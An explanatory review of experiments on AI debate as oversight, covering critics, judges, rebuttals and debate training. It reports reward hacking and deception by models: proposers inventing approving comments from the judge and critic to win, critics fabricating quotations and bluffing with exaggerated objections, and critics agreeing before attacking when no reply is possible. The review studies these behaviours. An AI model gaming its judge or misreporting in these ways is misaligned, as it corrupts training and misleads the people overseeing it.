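Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic helps a judge who can already see the problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

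The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches, the judge declares the solution correct or wrong. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution unopposed for two rounds. In two shorter versions without these speeches, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's opening. The proposer's solutions are the same in all four versions, so any difference in the verdicts comes from what else the judge read.

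The puzzles with Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash as judge show how the scoring works. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Consultancy: accepted | Consultancy: rejected | Debate: accepted | Debate: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 correct solutions | 74 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| 45 wrong solutions | 22 | 23 | 10 | 35 |

Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. For each of the two classes, let *h* be the number of solutions the judge labelled correctly and *e* the judge's total number of errors. The F1 score for that class is:

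2*h* / (2*h* + *e*)

In consultancy the judge made 23 errors. Its F1 score was 148/171, or 0.87, on correct solutions and 46/69, or 0.67, on wrong ones, for an average (macro-F1) of 0.77. In debate it made 10 errors, and its F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.88, which raised macro-F1 by 14 points to 0.91. Plain accuracy would overstate the skill of a judge that accepted every solution. Such a judge would be right on 62.5% of these puzzles, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38.

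The other pairings gave mixed results. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
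| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

In the last two pairings, the experiment was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about three to five points, but not a smaller gain.

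Where debate helped, most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, the number fell from 22 to 10. Across the three pairings where debate helped, accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all tasks, while the share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed roughly flat. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions matters more than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards faulty reasoning.

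Which errors the critic corrects also depends on the judge's bias. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. When it also saw the critic's opening, it accepted 33.3 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checks the critic's claims.

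The critic's lead is the difference between its macro-F1 and that of a judge who sees only the solution. On the Gemini puzzles the critic scored about 0.90 and the judge 0.72, a lead of about 18 points. For the smaller Qwen pairing on code the lead was only 0.7 points, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge. Debate can fail even when checking is easier than solving. Every debater model was better at recognising a correct solution than at producing one, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

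One programming problem shows how a judge can check a critic's claim. The task is to build a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement, checked off a list of edge cases and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked it out for itself, then tried a three-node tree that neither debater had mentioned and found that its subtree sizes added up to more than the requested total.

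The gpt-oss judge handled a similar critique very differently. The critic correctly said that the program failed when *n* = 0, where the correct answer is 1, but it said the program printed 0 when it actually prints 4. The judge wrote a table stating that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

In the earlier example, the judge could settle the dispute by running the program that finds the largest number. These judges had to trace code by reading it, so a counterexample helped only as far as they could follow it.

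The successful judges may not have checked the critic's claims independently. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an expanded account of the experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared verdicts on tasks the critic got right and tasks it got wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the fall must come from the difficulty of the tasks, because a good critic makes its mistakes on harder ones. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's success probably comes from the critic's better judgement, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" it.

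That is hard to reconcile with a judge that does its own checking 98% of the time. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, and Claude Opus assigned the rates without human review. A judge may also trace the code properly but only where the critic has pointed. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may also share blind spots.

Elasky and colleagues call their two conditions a hypothesis because the evidence for them comes from only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successes and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from these results whether either would be enough by itself. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure the critic's lead before relying on debate. But measuring it requires tasks with known answers, and debate is meant for tasks without them, so a developer would have to assume that the lead carries over to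 those tasks.

### Missed flaws and invented objections

An opposing reply can do harm if the critic invents a flaw in a correct solution. This happened less often than earlier work on model-written critiques might suggest. On the puzzles, the Gemini critic objected to one of the 75 correct solutions and the Opus critic to about 3%. On code, the larger Qwen and gpt-oss critics objected to between 4% and 5% of correct solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic to 16%.

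Critics overlooked real flaws much more often than they invented objections. The Gemini critic endorsed 22% of the wrong solutions, and the Opus and gpt-oss critics endorsed about half. The critics could agree with the proposer, which probably made them less likely to invent objections and more likely to miss flaws.

When a critic invented an objection, further argument didn't always make the critic drop it. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the right grid, which matched the proposer's, but misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its objection. In a programming task, another critic traced the code but left out a line that reduces a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated its trace. Both critics had been given the correction, but the rules didn't let a debater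 change sides after its opening.

### How much depends on the comparison

Debate's lead over consultancy can come from a poor consultancy score, as much of it did with the larger Qwen pairing on code. The judge had instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the solution. Under simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose by about eight points and the debate score by one, which cut the lead from 14 points to 7.3. A stronger judge, as large as the debaters, cut it to 3.3 points under the original instructions. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The debate score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all these versions.

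Extra computation doesn't explain the lead, at least on code. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

The expanded account adds three sets of competition mathematics problems and gives macro-F1 for all four versions of the experiment:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
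|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
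| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes among these eight pairings, including gpt-oss on maths, where debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. On maths, the proposer's one-sided defence led all three judges to accept more solutions than they should have, and the critic partly corrected this. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped on maths only with the larger Qwen pairing, by about five points. On the puzzles, and on code with the larger Qwen pairing, debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points, so those gains don't depend on a weak baseline.

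A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate only because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy. Debate raised it by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the puzzles and by 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen pairing, but by only 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two maths cases where debate succeeded. They also calculated what random verdicts with the same bias would score on code, and found that the bias could account for about one point of the 14-point gain.

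The same commenter called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial. Their results are therefore good evidence that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but much weaker evidence about the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

Faulty answer keys can also distort the comparison. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong when they saw a debate, and 30% when they saw only the solution. They blame faulty tests in the benchmark, because a judge who accepted a correct program would be counted as mistaken if the program had failed a faulty test.

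### Do rebuttals change the verdict?

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening. In seven of the eight pairings, adding the two rounds of rebuttals changed macro-F1 by less than two points in either direction. With the smaller Qwen pairing on maths, they lowered it by five points. In the original three successes, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of tasks.

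Rebuttals also add to the cost. Excluding the cost of writing the solutions, a puzzle run with Gemini cost about $0.13 when the judge saw only the critic's opening and $0.49 with a full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend one solution, one independent critique and a verdict for checking single answers. Their experiments involved no training, so they don't show whether rebuttals would help debaters learn.

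*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, found rebuttals more useful. It didn't train any models either, but imitated the effect of training by selecting the outputs that the judge scored highest. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off. The judge, a smaller model called Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes".

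For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom of the 50, its chance of selection is:

(*r*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>

The judge's favourite solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10, so raising *n* is like training the proposer harder to please the judge. Arcadia Alignment then measured how often the selected solution was correct, rather than how often the judge's verdicts were. A judge that wrongly accepts many solutions can still be useful if it gives the correct ones higher scores.

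On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selection without a critic made solutions more convincing but less often correct, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the effect, and a rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further. On ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of grid puzzles, selection alone raised accuracy by 20 points, and a rebuttal added to the gain. On formal proofs in the Lean language, a critic helped, but the rebuttal made the judge more likely to accept solutions and lowered the share that were correct.

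Longer transcripts don't explain the gains on programming and puzzles. When Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer an equal number of extra thinking tokens, debate still did better on those tasks, though not on the proofs. The experiment covered only 28 questions, which the researchers chose because Sonnet usually failed them. The pattern was similar on another 30 questions chosen more randomly.

Selecting the most damaging critiques or the most persuasive rebuttals made almost no difference on average. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's score over all the critiques improved the choice of solution a great deal, whereas picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The comment also reports that this kind of averaging beat a simple majority vote among solutions by about 20 points. By contrast, *Debate Training Reduces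 Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which debate used only to improve models' reasoning did no better than a majority vote with the same number of responses. Several independent critiques may therefore be a better use of computing power than another round with the same critic, though Elasky and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a second reply can add

The two studies used similar tasks, so their different results are more likely due to the critic's role. Elasky and colleagues' critic objected only when it thought the solution was wrong, so the judge learned something from whether it objected, even before reading its arguments. Arcadia Alignment told its critic to attack every solution and never concede, so the judge read attacks on correct solutions too. The proposer's rebuttal could then help the judge tell real flaws from invented ones.

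Arcadia Alignment's critics also wrote without a chance to think first. They often raised and then dropped several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critique like this leaves more for a rebuttal to correct than one worked out in advance.

The judge's inability to reason before answering seems less important, because Arcadia Alignment reached the same conclusions about critics and rebuttals when it let the judge reason on the programming problems. The inability could have mattered because a judge that can say only "yes" or "no" can't trace a program, so it might need the proposer to trace it in a rebuttal.

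In Elasky and colleagues' tests, a stronger judge gained less from the critic because it could find more flaws alone, while the weakest judges gained nothing because they couldn't use the critique. A second reply likewise doesn't help a judge who has already confirmed a counterexample or one who can't follow either side.

An example that Arcadia Alignment presents as a success shows what a sound rebuttal could have contributed. The program had to calculate how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from one sample. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found that they all seemed to fit, but still insisted the formula was wrong. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. According to a stronger critique, the answer for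 two arms of length one is 4, while the formula gives 6. With that critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The formula and the critique are both wrong. The first move takes the walker to one end, and from there it needs four more moves on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a specific number it hadn't checked. If the formula had given 5, the same critique would have been an equally specific argument against a correct result. The proposer would then have had to show the calculation in a rebuttal, and the judge would have had to follow it.

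This kind of help probably wasn't available on the Lean proofs. Whether a proof works can depend on the software library containing a particular lemma in the right form. The judge couldn't look this up, so a confident defence could raise the judge's score without giving it anything to check.

Rebuttals can't help if the critic misses the flaw, either. If the critic endorses a wrong solution, as the Opus critic did about half the time, the two sides have nothing to argue about, and more rounds only give the judge more reasons to accept it. A critic that has to argue against the solution, or a second, independent critic, would have a better chance of finding the flaw.

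The original case for many rounds was that two debaters could narrow an argument too long for the judge to check, such as the thousand-page proof, down to a single inference. The contest programs and grid puzzles in these experiments are short, and one input or one grid cell is often enough to show that a solution is wrong. Once the critic has named that input or cell, further rounds have nothing left to narrow down.

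## What do debaters learn when they are trained to win?

Most of the experiments described so far used models that had not been trained to debate. Irving and colleagues proposed training models to win debates. This could make the models' answers more accurate, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing the task better.

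### How a verdict becomes a reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study by Google DeepMind, turns verdicts into rewards as follows:

1. The proposer reads a mathematics question, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads all three texts and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, because its verdict can vary.
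4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes that accept its answer. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.
5. The training algorithm makes turns that earned high rewards more likely in future. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single vote would give one side the whole reward, so averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy. The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change either side's best strategy, because each still gains what the other loses.

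One model plays both roles, with different prompts. To train the critic, the algorithm has the model write several critiques of the same solution. Suppose one critique leaves the proposer with six votes and another leaves it with three. The critic receives a reward of 0.25 for the first and 0.625 for the second, so training moves it towards critiques like the second. To train the proposer, the algorithm compares several solutions to the same question. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what the model had learned, not to train it.

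### Self-play on reading comprehension

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The first success came in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024). They used QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was the more capable GPT-4 Turbo.

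Arnesen and colleagues first had to train the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though half of them were defending wrong answers. They trained it on earlier debates and consultancies that people had judged, until its stated probabilities were reliable enough to use as rewards.

The debaters learned from pairs of speeches. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. A standard method, direct preference optimization, would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the speeches scored *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub>, they trained the model to prefer the first with probability:

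1 / (1 + e<sup>−7(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>)

This gives 80% for scores of 0.8 and 0.6 but 52% for scores of 0.8 and 0.79, so a trivial difference has almost no effect.

Before this training, the model won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages of training. Afterwards it won 67%. When copies of the same version debated each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained version. Training a consultant to persuade the judge raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

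Replies probably contributed little to the gain in judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a speech for each answer but neither speaker has seen the other's. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with a single consultant. Judges were also equally accurate whether each debater had two turns or only one, which left no chance to reply.

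Training did change how the models used evidence. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants seem to have quoted much less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches were repeated from their first. The debaters' skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, which ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the training judge had. The consultants' skills carried over much less well, which suggests they had learned what appealed to one particular judge. An opponent can therefore discourage judge hacking during training even if it never refutes anything, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to an opponent's quotation.

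This experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's answers, because the researchers assigned the answers. In DeepMind's experiment, the proposer had to find its own answer.

### What happens without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debater trained on half of the problems and was tested on the other half, the validation set. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

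The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge sees the solution but no critique. They also rewarded the model directly for matching the correct answers, to estimate an upper limit on performance. This would be impossible on tasks without an answer key.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when models trained on their own judgments of answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at only 20%.

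One of DeepMind's transcripts shows how this can happen. In the problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day and puts each on top of a pile. The secretary always types the top letter. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given only that the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left. It had assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible choice gives 704.

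The proposer's solution didn't examine the assumption. It then invented approving comments from a judge and from a critic, whom the study calls Bob, although this debate had no critic. The comments included "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained such impersonations, and later nearly all did. Other solutions used authoritative language or declared the problem itself flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

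Tricks like these may spread easily from one question to another because they don't depend on the question. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The difference in reward was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on all questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

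### Measuring how well the judge is doing

To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and *FN* the number it rejects. Let *TN* be the number of wrong solutions it rejects and *FP* the number it accepts. Then:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

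A score of 1 means that every verdict is right, 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means that every verdict is wrong. The study gives its MCC results only as curves, but invented numbers show how the measure behaves. Suppose the proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Right verdicts | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
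|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hacked | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 84% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 72% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Hacked by the critic | 7 of 70 | 29 of 30 | 36% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Like macro-F1, the MCC falls when a judge accepts nearly everything. In the second row it falls by two-thirds, although 72% of the verdicts are still right. It also falls when the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side. In DeepMind's experiment the MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

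### Why the stable judge matters more than the two points

At its peak, the debate-trained model solved 74.7% of the validation problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the model that learned from correct answers. The researchers describe this as recovering 45% of the gap. With another decimal place, the calculation is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The researchers also put the probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

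Debate's peak accuracy was only two percentage points higher than the baseline's, a small gain for a more demanding method. Its more important advantage is that a developer wouldn't have to know when to stop training. With further training, debate's accuracy stayed near its peak, while the baseline's declined. The researchers could find the baseline's peak of 72.6% only because they had the correct answers. A developer without them would see the reward rising and have good reason to continue, and so might never obtain that result.

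Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. To see whether the players were still learning, they matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Critics seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training, and proposers after about 40%. Accuracy levelled off at around the same point and did not collapse, which suggests that debate did more than postpone judge hacking. The researchers say they don't fully understand why.

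Simpler remedies didn't work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary debates, a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which the researchers take as evidence that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The best-of-*n* experiment with Claude Sonnet described earlier is evidence against this, since optimising the critiques added little. But selecting among a model's existing outputs is a limited substitute for training it, because training can teach the model to write things it would almost never have written before.

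### What the critics learned

Early in training, DeepMind's critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did. They learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these objections convincing. They also learned to quibble about the wording of the question, such as by asking whether its numbers were real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

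One transcript in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contains the kind of critique that debate is supposed to produce. The task was to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8, where each quantity is the sum of three ratios that multiply to 1. The proposer calculated that the first sum must be at least about 3.62, assumed that it could equal 3.62, and gave the resulting product, about 15.86. The critic replied that the first sum cannot equal 3.62, because the equation that determines the three ratios would then have only one real solution instead of three.

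The judge failed to solve the problem itself, but it could check this objection. At 3.62 the three ratios would all have to be equal. Three equal positive numbers that multiply to 1 must each be 1, so their sum would be 3, not 3.62. The judge could reject the solution without finding the true minimum, which is about 15.97, slightly higher than the proposer's answer.

In another transcript, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself in the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked the algebra, saw that the proposer had handled this case correctly, and accepted the solution.

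By the end of training, critics attacked and quibbled in the same way whether their prompts told them to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. They did so because an honest concession helps the proposer win votes, which lowers the critic's reward.

In one test, the reward also led the proposer to ignore an instruction to mislead. The researchers told it to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it did so, though it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it solved the problems about as well as a normal proposer, probably because a correct solution was the easier way to win. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge was still inventing errors at the end of training. This is only a mild test of whether debate can correct a dishonest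 model, since a prompt is easier to override than a tendency the model has learned.

In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the research team argue that the critic may lie as long as the pressure makes the proposer's answers more accurate. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who has to make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty.

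The team admit that their critics did not quite fit the comparison with lawyers. The critics pointed out specific mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Such exaggeration is tolerable when the judge can see through it. DeepMind's standard judge mostly could, but only because the researchers had limited what the critic could write. A developer who wanted to show the critiques to people, or use them to check answers after training, would have a more serious problem, because the training never rewarded the critic for telling the truth.

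### Why critiques were limited to 150 words

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every question. The judge tended to believe longer arguments, and the critic also had the advantage of speaking second. Accuracy collapsed, probably because a proposer that loses no matter what it writes can't learn which solutions are better.

The researchers therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limits applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still reason in private at any length. All three limits produced similar accuracy. At 150 words the critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that judge hacking is probably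 the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

The drawback is that a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. The objection about 3.62 takes a few sentences, but a mistake deep inside a long proof might take a page to explain, and a judge who couldn't follow the short version would accept the solution. The critic also has to show that the final answer is wrong, because the judge's verdict depends only on that and a proposer can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. So even after the critic finds a bad step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking a single step.

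A fixed word limit is also a crude way to reduce the critic's advantage, because it shortens everything the critic writes, whether true or false. The researchers hope to replace it with better debate rules or stronger judges, and consider this an important problem for future work.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttal rounds at test time added almost nothing to a single critique. DeepMind's preliminary training runs with the standard judge gave a similar result. The researchers suspected that this judge was too good at solving the problems on its own to benefit from more help, so they made a weaker version by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words.

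Rebuttals helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's performance was most stable when the proposer could answer the critique, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable without a critic. The proposer was also most accurate with a rebuttal, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate without a critic. With a rebuttal, proposers trained by the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as those trained by the standard judge with only a critique.

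The weakened judge's MCC started lower, but with a rebuttal it declined no faster than the standard judge's did with a critique alone. The researchers think how fast MCC declines may matter more than where it starts. A judge that makes many mistakes can still train a proposer if the mistakes don't become more frequent as the proposer learns.

The debates were worse than those before the standard judge. The critics mainly bluffed, making up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Their valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The judge was easily swayed when the proposer could not reply. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

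A rebuttal is a natural way to expose an invented quotation, because the proposer can point out that the quotation isn't in its solution and the judge can check. An automatic quotation checker, like the one used in the QuALITY debates, might expose it with less text. The checker wouldn't help with a critic that quotes accurately and then claims a mathematical error that isn't there.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

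If critics bluff because a false objection earns the same reward as a true one, one alternative is to reward them only when the judge reaches the right verdict. DeepMind tested this with a frozen proposer and a critic trained on the correct answers.

The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for that alone, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognise wrong solutions, so the hard part was persuading the judge. Convincing the judge was also harder than ordinary criticism because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

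*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too stubborn to change its mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some support to the second explanation. In most of its tests on debates about science and technology, AI judges showed no improvement comparable to people's. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debates to 90% after them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. However, a fall in accuracy means that some judges changed their minds in the wrong direction, so it isn't evidence of stubbornness.

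The standard judge's stubbornness could also explain why it resisted the critics' quibbles. A judge that relies mainly on its own solution resists both misleading arguments and valid corrections. The weakened judge, which could reason less on its own, was more easily swayed by both. If this is right, making the judge more open to argument would help honest critics only if something else stopped the dishonest ones.

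Like measuring the critic's lead over the judge, this method requires questions with known answers, so it couldn't directly replace ordinary debate training.

### When accuracy rises while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics at about the same time, with a more worrying result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's solutions became more accurate than when it trained without an opponent, though less accurate than when it trained on the correct answers. But the judge's verdicts got worse, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions.

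The critic had learned to condemn every solution, good or bad, in harsh, emotional language. In debates where it spoke twice, it sometimes first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

A proposer can keep improving under such a judge if correct solutions still get more votes than wrong ones. Suppose that, under DeepMind's scheme, a harsh critique leaves a correct solution with two votes out of eight and a wrong one with one. A majority vote would reject both, but the proposer would earn 0.25 for the correct solution and 0.125 for the wrong one, so training would still favour the correct one. This stops working once no solution gets any votes, which may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit but not in those of Wells and colleagues.

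*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different results mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions. DeepMind's researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepMind's own models had more to learn about both solving and criticising.

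This may explain part of the rise in accuracy, since a handicapped model could have gained a good deal by learning to use its limited space better. But it poorly explains the judge hacking. DeepMind's critics also dominated the game on the harder problems until the researchers limited the length of their critiques. And in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the hacking was faster and more extreme with the weaker judge, for whom the task was far from easy, than with a judge as capable as the debaters.

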